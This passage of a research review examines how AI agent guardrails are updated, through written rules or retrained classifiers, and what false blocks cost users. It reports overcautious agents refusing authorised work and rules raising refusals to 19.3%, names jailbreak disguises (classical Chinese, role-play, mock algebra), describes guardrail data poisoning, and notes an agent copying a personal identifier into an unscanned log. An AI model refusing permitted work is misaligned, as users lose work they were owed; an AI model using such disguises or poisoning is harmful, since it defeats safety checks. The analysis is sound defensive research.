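A plain ban on editing tests would have prevented the same incident, but it would also have obstructed much ordinary programming. The system merges two rules only if they govern the same decision under equivalent conditions and prescribe the same safe response. A general rule can replace a specific one only if it doesn't restrict any more legitimate work. These steps reduced the 461 findings to 15 rules. The agent loads only the rules relevant to the current instruction.

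AgentGuard's rules are instructions that the agent reads before acting. They do not intercept tool calls or change permissions, so nothing further stops an agent that ignores a rule.

Dai and Wang tested the rules on 100 other tasks, using Claude Code with the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. Each task contained several legitimate steps and one planted problem, such as an unsafe request, a missing file or an ambiguous instruction. The agent attempted each task three times with the rules and three times without them.

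| Outcome, as a share of 300 runs | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| Took an abnormal action | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| Handled the planted problem correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% |
| Completed all feasible legitimate work | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| Refused or abandoned legitimate work | 0% | 19.3% |
| Succeeded on every count | 21.7% | 35.0% |

The seven-point drop in completed work is not statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 17 points to a gain of 3, so a substantial loss remains possible. The increase in refusals is significant.

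Three reviewers also judged the rules' effect on each of the 300 runs and found 129 safety gains, 32 adverse effects and 139 runs with no effect. The adverse count understates the harm to users because it excludes 29 runs in which the rules prevented an abnormal action but also made the agent drop legitimate work. With the 26 adverse cases that involved lost work, the total is 55 runs (18%), or about three for every seven runs with a safety gain.

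The reviewers agreed closely with one another, but they could see which runs had used the rules, which may have influenced their judgements. All the runs began from the same code repository, and every task contained a trap. Ordinary development work has far fewer traps, so the rules would help less often. The test also could not measure how often the rules would interrupt a task without a trap.

### Telling the agent what to correct

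Dai and Wang say the main remaining problem is getting an agent to carry on safely after a rule applies. Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian Agent Bench*, test a design intended to do that. Most of them work at Vectara, which sells a platform for agents. They first classified how agents failed on their benchmark, GuardianAgentBench, which has 580 scenarios in areas such as customer service, email and finance. When Claude Opus 4.5 ran on LlamaIndex, a framework for building agents, 46% of its failures involved a missing tool call and 22% a repeated one. Wrong tools and wrong parameters accounted for about 15% each.

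They then built three checks that examine a proposed tool call before it runs:

- **Argument validation** looks for missing or unsuitable values, such as an absent customer number.
- **Tool coverage** looks for a necessary step that the agent skipped.
- **Relevance and cost** looks for redundant or irrelevant calls.

If a check fails, the agent receives an explanation, revises its plan and tries again. After two failed retries, the system blocks the call and alerts a person. A refund agent that tried to pay before looking up the order would get an instruction to look it up first, and an honest customer could still receive her money. Naik and colleagues call the checks rule-based, but a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, makes all three judgements, so the checks are less predictable than fixed code.

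With Opus 4.5 on LlamaIndex, the checks turned 30 of 151 failed scenarios (19.9%) into successes and wrongly blocked 2 of the 429 (0.5%) that had originally succeeded. Across six models, they raised the overall score by 2.8 to 7.7 points. Safety instructions in the agent's prompt did less for every model, with effects from a 0.3-point loss to a 5.5-point gain.

The 0.5% is encouraging, but it counts only scenarios that ended badly. If a check challenged a correct tool call and the agent got it through on the second attempt, the scenario still counted as a success, although the user waited longer. Naik and colleagues also designed the checks around failures they observed on the benchmark, so the result doesn't show how the checks would perform on unfamiliar failures. Sonnet 4.5 both ran the checks and graded the results, so it could miss the same error twice, although its grades matched human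 annotations in 56 of 60 sampled cases.

Most of these failures were also mistakes in carrying out a permitted task. Corrective feedback suits such mistakes because a correct version of the action exists. An undeserved refund has no correct version, and explaining why it was blocked could help a manipulated agent find wording that gets past the guardrail.

### Adding rules or rebuilding the set

The simplest way to maintain a rule set is to add a rule after each failure. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty, 2026) describes this approach at Microsoft, where engineers turned accepted code-review comments into instructions for coding agents. A comment became a rule if the engineer who received it decided that the mistake would plausibly recur in another context. The set grew from 5 behavioural rules to 18 in about a month.

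Two of those rules contradicted each other. Rule 1 required programs to release every resource of a certain kind after use. Rule 8 barred agents from releasing a particular network client when the software framework had supplied it, because the framework manages that client. Each rule made sense for its own case, and they conflicted only where the cases overlapped. The team found the contradiction in a code review and narrowed Rule 1.

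Such conflicts become harder to spot as the set grows, because each new rule can clash with any earlier one. Five rules form 10 possible pairs, and 18 form 153. Rules can also clash even when their wording is not contradictory. In the repository that Hassanzadeh Aliabadi studied, agents had to log every fix for a repeatable failure. One agent removed a personal identifier from a file and then copied it into the log entry about the removal, and the secret scanner did not check that entry.

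Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty saw no recurrence of nine types of error after adding rules against them. Their count of 74 "session-exposures" adds together the later sessions for each rule, whether or not the error could have occurred in them. For example, the agent could not wrongly release a network client in a session that never used one. The study also had no comparison group without the rules.

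If a language model proposes the additions, some may address failures that never happened. In *Phantom Guardrails*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave five models records of a simple board game in which every move was legal. The records included a harmless pattern, a repeated square, that resembles a rule in other board games. In 15 of 60 runs, the models proposed a guardrail against a rule violation that had not occurred, although one model accounted for 11 of the 15. No model proposed one when the records lacked the pattern. The proposals also stopped when the prompt no longer presupposed failures, or when it stated that the list of rules was complete.

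The researchers then let models add guardrails over four rounds, accepting any addition that didn't make the results worse. Afterward, 11 of 60 sets contained the needless guardrail, and the process had no way to remove it. When the researchers accepted an addition only if the model cited a real failure that it would have prevented, no set contained the needless guardrail, and every set still gained the guardrails it needed. The needless guardrail was harmless in this game because it had nothing to block, but a customer-service rule based on an imagined pattern of fraud might block many legitimate requests.

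*Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) says that only ever adding lessons leads to duplicates, outdated advice, overgeneralised lessons and contradictions. It recommends deciding whether to add each new lesson, merge it with another, use it to replace an old one, quarantine it or reject it. In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's measurements, rule text grew from 4,921 words to 17,366 in 18 days. A manual clean-up soon afterwards cut it by about a third, to 11,877, but three weeks later it had reached 15,122.

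Rebuilding means keeping the failures permanently and deriving the rules from them again. LiSA keeps all its reports and regroups its policies at each update, so a new report can show that an older policy was too broad. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (2026) learns the whole rule set from scratch in each round, so it can relax old conditions as well as tighten them. That system protects software that manages network traffic, and its rules are numerical thresholds, which are much easier to relearn than a written refund policy.

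The evidence that rebuilding works better than just adding policies is mostly indirect. In *RIMRULE* (2026), consolidating rules learned from failed tool use reduced their number by 7% on one benchmark and 20% on another while improving accuracy. However, the tests measured task performance, not safety. Kim and colleagues removed LiSA's local rules and evidence gate to see what each contributed, but they did not compare rebuilding with adding policies.

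Consolidation can also erase important cases. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) warns that unusual events and exceptions can disappear when a system merges specific memories into general ones. If a shop has one report of fraud by an employee among hundreds about forgetful customers, a merged policy could easily omit it. The shop could keep severe incidents as separate test cases that every rebuilt set of policies has to pass. It would also need to retest old cases unrelated to the new reports, because a rebuild can change those decisions too.

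Whichever method a team uses, it needs a way to remove rules. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi replayed five old failures on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, with and without the fixes. The agent finished four of the tasks, and in three of those the failure did not occur even without its fix. All 30 sessions took ten minutes and cost about $3.55, so a team could afford to repeat the replay often. But three runs per condition are too few to justify retiring a guardrail against serious harm. If a failure doesn't occur in three independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. In the replay of the destructive `git reset`, no run attempted the command, so the guardrail against it was not tested.

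## When is it worth retraining the guardrail?

A written rule works best when someone can describe what the guardrail got wrong, but some failures are hard to describe. An attacker can hide the same forbidden request in a role-play, a cipher or a page of mock algebra, and a rule against one disguise does little to stop the others. Many guardrails are small classifiers that do not take written rules as input. They are trained on labelled examples to separate harmful text from harmless text, so a team changes them by adding examples and retraining. Retraining can cover wordings that nobody listed, but it can also change decisions on requests unrelated to the failure.

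Without retraining, a classifier gets worse as attackers change their methods. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on the first month of a ten-month collection of 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from 2023. Over the next nine months, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. When they retrained a detector every week on its own verdicts, with no new human labels, the miss rate fell from 4% to 0.3% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. This worked because most jailbreaks changed gradually. If a detector mistakes a completely new kind of attack for a harmless request, training on its own verdicts reinforces the mistake.

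*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of retraining a guardrail quickly after seeing only a few attacks, instead of trying to build one that resists all jailbreaks. The researchers took one successful example of each of six jailbreak methods and had a language model write variants, making up to 1,000 attempts per method. They then trained an input classifier on the results and on harmless requests. This cut the success rate of attacks using the same methods by a factor of more than 240, and of attacks using altered versions by a factor of more than 15. On average, about 1.3% of attacks succeeded when the training data included the variants, and about 12% when it didn't.

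Peng and colleagues also tested rules in the form of text patterns, which did well against the observed methods but lost much more of their effect against altered versions. The retrained classifier refused only slightly more harmless requests than before, probably partly because the harmless requests for training and testing came from the same collection of chats. Peng and colleagues warned that a quick response may not be enough where a single harmful answer could do serious damage, since the defender has to see an attack succeed first.

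### One round at Sangfor

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen et al., 2026) describes a production system, SESG, that automates most of this process. The Chinese technology company Sangfor has used SESG to update its commercial guardrail since April 2026. The guardrail is a 1.7-billion-parameter classifier that labels a single request, or a request and its reply, as harmful or benign. It does not judge tool calls or long conversations, so it is closer to a safety classifier than to a check on refunds.

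Two kinds of failure can prompt retraining. In the first, attackers put a familiar harm into a new form, for example by rewriting a request in classical Chinese. Sangfor's security staff look for these in customer reports, their own attack exercises, research papers and online forums. In the second, the wording is ordinary but the guardrail has not been trained on the subject, such as advice that helps people gamble. Sangfor mostly hears about these from customers, such as a bank that notices gambling requests getting through.

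To find new subjects that nobody has reported, SESG measures how far each live conversation is from the guardrail's training data. An embedding model turns a conversation x into a list of numbers, φ(x), so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. SESG finds the ten training conversations x′ closest to x and averages their distances:

s(x) = (1/10) × Σ [1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′))]

The cosine is close to 1 when two texts mean nearly the same thing. The novelty score is 1 minus the average of the ten cosines, so an average of 0.9 gives a score of 0.1. SESG scores each training conversation against the rest and sets its cut-off at the 99th percentile of those scores. It groups the live conversations that score above the cut-off and sends a group to a person once it has at least 30 conversations.

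The score measures unfamiliarity, not harm. Even if live traffic looked exactly like the training data, about 1% of conversations would exceed the cut-off. A product launch could also produce a large group of unfamiliar but harmless questions. Sangfor's staff therefore decide whether each group is a new harm, a harmless change in traffic or noise. Ming and colleagues do not report how often the groups turned out to be harmful, or how many threats the score flagged before a customer found them.

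After confirming a threat, the staff describe it, define its boundary and attach at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half benign. If the threat is a new disguise, such as classical Chinese, the models work out how it changes a text and apply it to plain requests that Sangfor has already labelled. They disguise harmless requests too, so the guardrail cannot succeed by blocking everything in classical Chinese.

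### Why the benign examples have to be difficult

For a new subject, all the benign examples are close to the boundary because they share the subject of the harmful ones but have a different purpose. Without them, a classifier could do well in training by recognizing the subject alone. If every harmful example mentions betting and every benign one is about parcels, a classifier that blocks any mention of betting gets a perfect score. In use, it would block a bank customer's request to stop betting payments on her card.

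One pair in the paper concerns gas leaks. The harmful text is an instruction to switch on an exhaust fan, which can ignite the gas, and the benign text is an instruction to open the windows and leave. Both are confident household advice about the same hazard, so the classifier has to learn which instruction is dangerous.

Near-boundary examples are also easy to mislabel. SESG has a language model check each label against criteria drawn from the staff's description and sends examples that fail back for rewriting. For gambling, the criteria exempt probability theory and warnings about addiction, but not betting tips presented as academic analysis.

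### Training on the deployed model's errors

SESG next runs the deployed guardrail eight times on each example. It counts an example as hard if the guardrail gets it wrong at least once or has an average confidence of 0.8 or less. SESG keeps every hard example. It also keeps up to one easy example for every four hard ones on the side where the guardrail does worse, and up to one for every two on the other side.

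Suppose 1,200 harmful and 400 benign examples are hard for the guardrail. SESG would add 300 easy harmful examples and 200 easy benign ones, for a total of 1,500 harmful and 600 benign. Most of the training examples would then be hard harmful ones, which are the guardrail's main weakness, while the easy benign examples would help keep it from overcorrecting and blocking too much.

SESG trains each new guardrail from the same base model, a general language model, using the examples it has kept from all rounds. Sangfor can therefore discard a bad version without passing its faults on to the next. An overview formula in the paper has training start from the deployed guardrail, but the detailed account specifies the base model.

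SESG deploys the new version if its F1 score (from 0 to 100) is at least 95 on the new threat and has dropped by no more than 5 points on any earlier one. If the version scores below 90 on the new threat, SESG generates new data. In all other cases, SESG trains the version further with reinforcement learning that penalises misses more heavily than false blocks. If a second attempt at handling the threat fails, a person takes over.

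### Opposite errors on two threats

The guardrail that Sangfor had deployed on 30 March made opposite errors on two of the new threats. It caught only 42.58% of harmful gambling requests. It caught 97.38% of harmful role-play requests, but it also blocked 66.87% of the benign ones (430 of 643). A benign role-play request might ask a chatbot to play a Roman fire officer directing an evacuation.

The 66.87% is probably higher than the rate for benign role-play in general, because Sangfor built the test sets partly from benign traffic that the guardrail had wrongly blocked. The table shows the original guardrail and four retrained versions, which differ in the examples SESG kept from the new batch.

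| Examples kept from the batch | Harmful gambling requests caught | Benign gambling-related requests blocked | Harmful role-play caught | Benign role-play blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guardrail) | 42.58% | 17.79% | 97.38% | 66.87% |
| All 4,000 | 96.92% | 2.01% | 97.62% | 1.40% |
| Hard only | 89.92% | 8.77% | 89.37% | 3.11% |
| Hard and easy, with the two rates swapped | 96.64% | 8.02% | 95.32% | 1.40% |
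| Hard and easy, as SESG does it | 98.88% | 1.50% | 97.70% | 1.71% |

Retraining greatly reduced the main type of error on both threats without increasing the other type. Most of that gain came from the new examples rather than from SESG's selection among them, since training on the whole batch did almost as well on gambling and equally well on role-play. SESG's selection used fewer examples, 2,740 for gambling and 2,235 for role-play, which also reduces later training because every later version trains on them again.

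Most of the evidence that the balance of easy examples matters comes from gambling. When Ming and colleagues swapped the two rates, the guardrail trained on fewer easy benign examples and blocked 8.02% of benign requests instead of 1.50%. On role-play, the swap slightly reduced false blocks. Training on the hard examples alone was worse on both threats. On role-play it lowered F1 by about 5 points, to about 93.6, as calculated from the paper's other results. The paper reports an F1 of 89.37 and a loss of 8 to 9 points, but 89.37 is also its figure for the share of harmful requests caught, so it looks like a copying error.

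Two of the six rounds the paper describes in detail needed the reinforcement stage. It raised F1 from 92.65 to 96.65 on classical Chinese and from 93.46 to 98.44 on role-play. But correcting for one disguise can make the guardrail worse at another. In the role-play round, the reinforcement stage also lowered the score on requests disguised as mathematics, which the guardrail had not yet trained on, from 73.19 to 68.67.

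### Speed, and the threat it could not handle

A round of retraining with SESG takes about 16 hours, or 24 with the reinforcement stage. Of the 16 hours, staff spend about two on confirmation and preparation. Generating data takes five, checking it takes three, and training takes six on eight high-end graphics processors. Sangfor's manual process took 40 to 90 hours. Ming and colleagues say that SESG needs roughly a fifth of the time, but that is true only compared with the slowest manual rounds. The 16 to 24 hours also exclude the time before anyone notices a threat, which may be much longer than the round itself.

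From April to June 2026, SESG closed 14 of 15 new threats, whereas the staff had previously handled three or four a month. SESG failed twice on the remaining threat, an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that write its examples are weak in such languages. The staff then took over.

"Closed" means the new version met the deployment rule. Ming and colleagues do not report how often each threat got through after release. They repeated the six rounds on three other base models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and found similar improvements, so the result does not seem to depend on one model.

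### What F1 leaves out

Sangfor has a commercial interest in these results. Two of the eight authors work there, and the lead author did the research as an intern there. The company chose the six threats the paper presents in detail and labelled the data under its own policy, whose ten harm categories include subverting state power and damaging the national reputation. The scores therefore measure agreement with that policy, and another company might consider some of the "correct" blocks mistakes. Sangfor has released the test sets, so outsiders can check the labels and rerun the tests.

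A larger problem is that the deployment rule sets no limit on false blocks. The role-play test has 1,260 harmful and 643 benign cases. A guardrail that caught all the harmful cases could wrongly block 132 of the benign ones, or about 20%, and still score just over 95, so the rule would have allowed it. SESG's guardrail did far better than this.

F1 is even less informative about false blocks when a test has few benign cases. The test for dangerous safety advice has 128 harmful cases and 56 benign ones, and the final version scored 99.22. Either two misses and no false blocks or two false blocks and no misses would give about that score, so the final version's false-positive rate on this test could be 0% or 3.6%.

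Three further tests contain only attacks, which Sangfor reproduced from published research or took from the researchers' data. A guardrail that blocked everything would score 100 on them. Precision is always perfect when every case is harmful, so F1 depends only on recall, which equals F1 / (2 − F1) with F1 as a fraction. The final version scored 94.03 for classical Chinese, 97.08 for role-play and 92.36 for symbolic logic. It had learned more than the wording of Sangfor's own traffic, but it still missed about 11% of the classical Chinese attacks, 6% of the role-play attacks and 14% of the symbolic logic attacks.

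Losses within the 5-point tolerance could also add up, because SESG compares each version only with the one before it. The score on an earlier threat could fall from 98 to 73 over five rounds, losing 5 points each time, without breaking the rule. In the six published rounds, no main threat ended more than 0.6 points below its score when the guardrail first learned it. A fixed minimum score for each threat would guard against slow decline in future rounds.

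The paper does not report a false-positive rate on ordinary customer traffic. Its benign test cases are difficult, so the rate on everyday requests may be lower than the 1.50% and 1.71% measured on those cases. But the cases cover only the six threats, so they cannot show whether training the guardrail on gambling makes it block more questions about investing.

Six public benchmarks partly fill this gap. On XSTest, which tests for exaggerated refusals, F1 rose from 79.74 to 82.68 over the six rounds, which is reassuring. On an OpenAI moderation benchmark, F1 fell from 77.75 to 73.76 in the gambling round and recovered in the next. The deployment rule covers only earlier threats, so a drop like this would not have stopped the release. Sangfor could get a more direct answer by running a new version in shadow mode, where it records verdicts without enforcing them, and having people label a random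 sample of what it would have blocked.

### Letting a detector start the update

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) designed AdaptiveGuard to update itself without a person confirming each threat. They built it after finding that Llama Guard caught 72% of plainly worded harmful requests but only 12% after they encoded the requests as strings of letters and digits. AdaptiveGuard compares each request with the average safe and the average unsafe training example, allowing for how much the examples normally vary. If the request is unusually far from both, AdaptiveGuard treats it as out of distribution, meaning unlike its training data, and updates itself.

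The updates use LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original model unchanged. This is meant to limit forgetting, in which a model loses older abilities as it learns new ones. Both LoRA and full retraining reached a median of 100% on new attacks, but F1 on ordinary-language requests was 85% after LoRA and 80% after full retraining on the new attacks. SESG avoids this kind of forgetting by including the old examples every time it retrains.

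AdaptiveGuard needed a median of two updates to reach its best result on a new attack, but the test favoured it because Yang and colleagues trained it only on requests that the detector had correctly identified as jailbreaks. The detector's published precision and recall imply that it also flagged about 3.5% of ordinary-language requests. In a stream of 10,000 requests with 100 jailbreaks, it would flag about 96 jailbreaks and 350 ordinary requests. If AdaptiveGuard were trained to treat all of these as attacks, it could start blocking harmless requests that look unusual. The base model was also GPT-2, a small, old model, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that larger or newer models may behave differently.

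Ming and colleagues compared the two systems on Sangfor's six threats. The table gives F1, with SESG's scores taken after the sixth round.

| Threat | Original guardrail | AdaptiveGuard | SESG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 72.68 | 93.59 | 96.24 |
| Role-play | 84.13 | 94.49 | 97.87 |
| Requests disguised as mathematics | 57.95 | 92.52 | 97.00 |
| Gambling | 52.42 | 86.35 | 98.20 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 60.96 | 70.05 | 99.22 |
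| False claims about territory | 21.56 | 18.80 | 99.12 |

AdaptiveGuard came fairly close on the three disguises and did much worse on the last two subjects. A false claim about which country a city belongs to looks like any other sentence, so the detector never flagged such claims and AdaptiveGuard never trained on them. On the other four threats, Ming and colleagues helped AdaptiveGuard by giving it SESG's full batch of examples, even though the detector had flagged only 20–60% of them.

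The gaps on the last two rows are large mostly because people had already confirmed the threats for SESG and written down what was wrong, whereas AdaptiveGuard had to detect them from the text. The comparison is good evidence that detectors of unusual wording miss harmful content in ordinary language, but it does not show that SESG would have found those threats without its staff and customers.

### Choosing between a rule and retraining

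Retraining is worthwhile when the same failure keeps recurring in different wording, the text contains enough information to judge it, and the team can get plenty of labelled examples. It also suits guardrails that must be fast and cheap to run because they check every message. Sangfor's case meets all these conditions.

The shop's false approval claims fail the second condition, because a classifier cannot learn to tell true claims from false ones when the wording is the same. Retraining could help only if the guardrail also received the staff notes, and in that case a rule that requires a recorded approval would be simpler.

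Rules are also better when examples are scarce. Kim and colleagues designed LiSA for guardrails that fail rarely and get only occasional user reports, conditions they consider poorly suited to retraining. When speed is less important, OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends a model that reads a written policy alongside each text if the harm is still changing or developers have too few examples. But classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can perform better, according to OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*. Sangfor needed only a few thousand new examples per threat, but it had already trained its original guardrail on about 200,000.

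Some approaches fall between the two. The guardrail in *Persona Guardrail* includes a classifier, but its developers mainly refine a readable list of permitted and forbidden intents instead of retraining it. In *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the system stores lessons as small programs, which it audits independently and refines over time. A team can also respond in stages. A narrow rule or a tighter permission can stop an active attack within minutes, and the team can remove it once a retrained guardrail handles the attack without blocking similar legitimate requests.

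Retraining also gives attackers a way to influence the guardrail, because some of its training data comes from people the team does not know. *Rapid Poison* (2026) found that corrupting 1% of the training data in a rapid-response system could produce false-positive rates of up to 100% on chosen harmless requests, or false-negative rates of up to 96% on attacks. A bad written rule can also do damage, but a reviewer can read it, while the effect of a few bad training examples may go unnoticed until someone tests for it.

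Ming and colleagues keep human confirmation partly for this reason. People check the 30 or so examples that start a round, but not all 4,000 that follow. Thirty similar conversations could also come from a single account, so a team that uses a novelty score should count separate sources as well as messages. *Persona Guardrail* limits how many examples each source can contribute and prevents the component that proposes a change from altering labels or approving its own proposal.

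If a poisoned batch gets through, retraining from the base model will not remove it, because SESG trains every later version on all the examples it has kept. Sangfor would have to find the batch, delete it and train again. Training takes about six hours, but finding the batch could take much longer unless the company has recorded where each example came from.

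## What does a false block cost the user, and how is it measured?

A false-positive rate counts every false block equally, although some harm users far more than others. If a guardrail stops an agent from reading a file, a developer may lose ten seconds approving a retry. If it stops a refund, an honest customer may wait days for her money or give up on it.

The harm from a false block also depends on whether anyone is watching the agent. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a customer article published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who started an agent at 10 p.m. The agent ran until 5 a.m. and produced three sets of proposed code changes. If a false block had halted it at 10:15, the engineer would have lost most of the night's work.

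### Workarounds, delay and distrust

After many blocks, the agent looks for another way to do the task. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured the burden this creates by running 12 combinations of model and agent software on 89 command-line tasks, with and without restrictions of the kind companies use. The strictest setting limited network access to approved sites, made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator rights. These limits are fixed, unlike guardrails that judge each action, but the tasks contained no planted attacks, so the results show how restrictions affect ordinary work.

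All 12 combinations completed fewer tasks and cost more per task under the strictest setting. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, by 7.1 percentage points, but its cost per task rose by 167%. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell by 18.3 points, while its cost per task rose by only 21%. A team that measured only completed tasks would miss most of the harm to Grok 4.5's users.

The restrictions made seven of the tasks impossible. On the other 82, success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. The agents rarely gave up early, and most of the additional failures were runs that hit the time limit or ended with a wrong solution. Successful runs under the restrictions also took 13% longer and used 26% more tokens than successful runs of the same tasks without them.

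Davidovich and colleagues ran one task 100 times in each setting. The success rate stayed at 84%, but the median cost nearly tripled. The agent had built workarounds, such as compiling tools from source. On another task, the success rate fell from 90% to 29%, and failed runs cost about as much as successful ones. The agents saw only ordinary error messages, so they might waste less time if the messages explained why an action was blocked.

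False alarms can also make people trust a tool less. *Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools* (2026) reviews research on programs that scan code for vulnerabilities. More than two-thirds of the papers it covers describe false positives as a recurring problem for developers, who can spend hours investigating a fault that doesn't exist. Developers commonly respond by putting the finding on an ignore list. Users of an agent may go further and switch the protection off after a few false blocks, which would leave them without it when the agent later attempts something dangerous.

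### Why a small rate can matter

Suppose a guardrail has a false-positive rate of 0.4% and a recall of 83%, which are rates Anthropic has published for the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. In a session with 200 legitimate actions, the probability of at least one false block is

1 − (1 − 0.004)^200 ≈ 0.55

The average is 0.8 false blocks per session, so a developer who runs two such sessions a day would see about eight in a five-day week.

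This calculation assumes that the guardrail checks all 200 actions, is equally likely to err on each, and makes its errors independently. In practice, errors tend to cluster. For example, if the guardrail doesn't recognise a company's server, it may block every attempt to reach that server. If false blocks always came in groups of four, the average would still be 0.8 per session, but only about 18% of sessions would have any, and those sessions would be much more frustrating.

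As in the refund example, precision is low when dangerous actions are rare. At the same rates, among 100,000 actions of which 100 are dangerous, the guardrail would correctly block 83 and wrongly block about 400 of the 99,900 legitimate ones:

precision = 83 / (83 + 400) ≈ 17%

If 1,000 of the actions were dangerous, precision would be about 68%. Both results depend on the two rates holding for this traffic, which may differ from the data the company used to measure them.

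A precision of 17% may still be acceptable. With 400 false blocks for every 83 correct ones, the guardrail is worthwhile if a dangerous action would do more than about five times as much harm as a false block. Deleting a production database easily meets that condition, but overwriting a temporary file may not.

### What Gusto's denial rate leaves open

Vorwerck reports that roughly 10% of sessions at Gusto included a denial, based on one team's analysis of its own transcripts since mid-May 2026.

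The same figure could arise if all, or none, of the denials at Gusto were mistaken. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, about 10% of sessions with 26 legitimate actions and no dangerous ones would contain a false block. One Gusto engineer told Vorwerck that the classifier had stopped him for a good reason, but a favourable account in a vendor's article is weak evidence about the other denials.

Gusto could estimate the share of denials that are false by having people judge a random sample of them. A sample of 100 would give an estimate accurate to within about 10 percentage points. The company would also need to count the denials in each session, because a session with one denial and a session with twenty count the same in the 10% figure.

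### Choosing a measure

No single measure covers all the costs to users.

| Measure | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate per action | How often the guardrail blocks a legitimate action | Session length and the harm from each block |
| Share of sessions with any block | How widely the guardrail interrupts work | Whether the blocks were right, and repeated blocks in one session |
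| Task completion with and without the guardrail | How much work users lose | Extra time and money spent on tasks that still succeed |
| Overrides and successful appeals | Which blocks users or reviewers reversed | Users who gave up, and overrides of correct blocks |
| Time and computing cost | The burden of retries and workarounds | Work that users no longer attempt |
| Abandonment | How many users leave after a block | Frustrated users who have no alternative |
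| Any of these by user group or language | Who bears the cost | Small groups with too few cases to measure |

Task completion is the measure closest to what users want, but a faulty test can distort it. Davidovich and colleagues found five tasks whose automatic checks required an incidental detail that the restrictions prevented, such as installing a tool in one specific folder. On one of these tasks, measured success under the restrictions rose from 0% to 80.6% after they corrected the check. The agents had built the tool in a folder that the original check didn't cover.

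The number of false refusals also depends on where a team counts them. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) counts a false refusal whenever a harmless prompt gets no answer, whether a filter blocked it or the model itself refused. The unprotected model refused 8 of 100 harmless prompts, and adding a guard model raised the total by 18, to 26. A system prompt that primed the model to refuse raised the total to 39 without any filter blocking a prompt, so a log of filter blocks would have missed those refusals.

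An overall false-positive rate can hide large differences between users. Suppose 90% of actions come from sessions in English, with a false-positive rate of 0.3%, and 10% from sessions in another language, with a rate of 1.3%. The overall rate is 0.4%, but in a session of 200 independently checked actions, the chance of at least one false block is 45% in English and 93% in the other language. The team needs enough labelled legitimate actions in each language to find such a gap.

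### Harmless cases that look harmful

Random samples of ordinary traffic contain few of the legitimate requests that guardrails tend to block by mistake, so researchers write them deliberately. *XSTest* (2023), an early collection of safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, found that several leading chat models overreacted to particular words and so refused many of the questions. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of 4.80% on XSTest for its guardrail, Arbiter. As an example of safe wording that looks unsafe, it gives "kill" used to mean ending a computer process.

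Prompt-injection detectors have a similar weakness, which Li and Liu (2024) call over-defence in *InjecGuard*, whose detector is now known as PIGuard. They compared word frequencies to find words, such as "ignore", that are much more common in attacks than in harmless text. A language model and three human reviewers filtered the list, and a model then wrote harmless sentences containing one, two or three of the remaining words. The resulting test, NotInject, has 339 sentences.

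One detector classified a question about ignoring a warning in some code as an attack. All the sentences in NotInject are harmless, but each of the four open-source detectors tested classified at least 40% of them as attacks. The false-positive rate on everyday messages would be much lower, since most don't contain words like "ignore". Two other guardrails, LakeraGuard and Llama Guard 3, did much better on NotInject but were weaker at detecting real attacks.

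To correct the bias, Li and Liu ran their own detector on each token in its vocabulary. A single word or fragment can't be a prompt injection, so any token the detector flagged revealed a bias. They generated 1,000 harmless sentences from combinations of the flagged tokens and added them to the training data. The retrained detector averaged over 83% accuracy across attacks, ordinary text and NotInject. Checks on tool calls have the same weakness. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi found that a harmless documentation edit was blocked because the edit quoted a forbidden command.

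Tests for false blocks in agents need whole tasks as well as sentences. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) found that every defence it tested substantially increased refusals of the harmless tasks in AgentHarm, which agents without a defence rarely refused. The loss in performance came more from these refusals than from poor work on tasks the agents attempted.

In *AgentBoundary*, Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026) separated how risky a task looks from whether the agent is authorised to do it. They created three variants of each harmful task, using the same tools and workflows. One variant looks risky but is authorised, and another looks routine but requires an unauthorised action. An agent that pays attention to authorisation should complete the first and refuse the second. The table shows results for five of the 17 agents they tested.

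| Agent | Completed authorised tasks that looked risky | Acted safely on unauthorised tasks that looked routine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B Uncensored | 90.2% | 66.4% |

Kimi K3 completed twice as many of the authorised tasks as GPT-5.5 and was just as safe on the unauthorised ones, so GPT-5.5's low completion rate was not necessary for its safety. Not every failure was a refusal. SmolLM3-3B, a very small model, completed only 4.6% of the authorised tasks that looked risky and scored even lower, 2.6%, across the whole test, which suggests that it lacked the ability. The two Qwen results are better evidence of excessive caution, since the uncensored version completed far more of the tasks.

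These results concern the agents' own refusals. An outside guardrail could also block some authorised tasks that an agent was willing to complete. The team would have to run the tasks with and without the guardrail to measure how many it blocks.

### Task success with protections switched on

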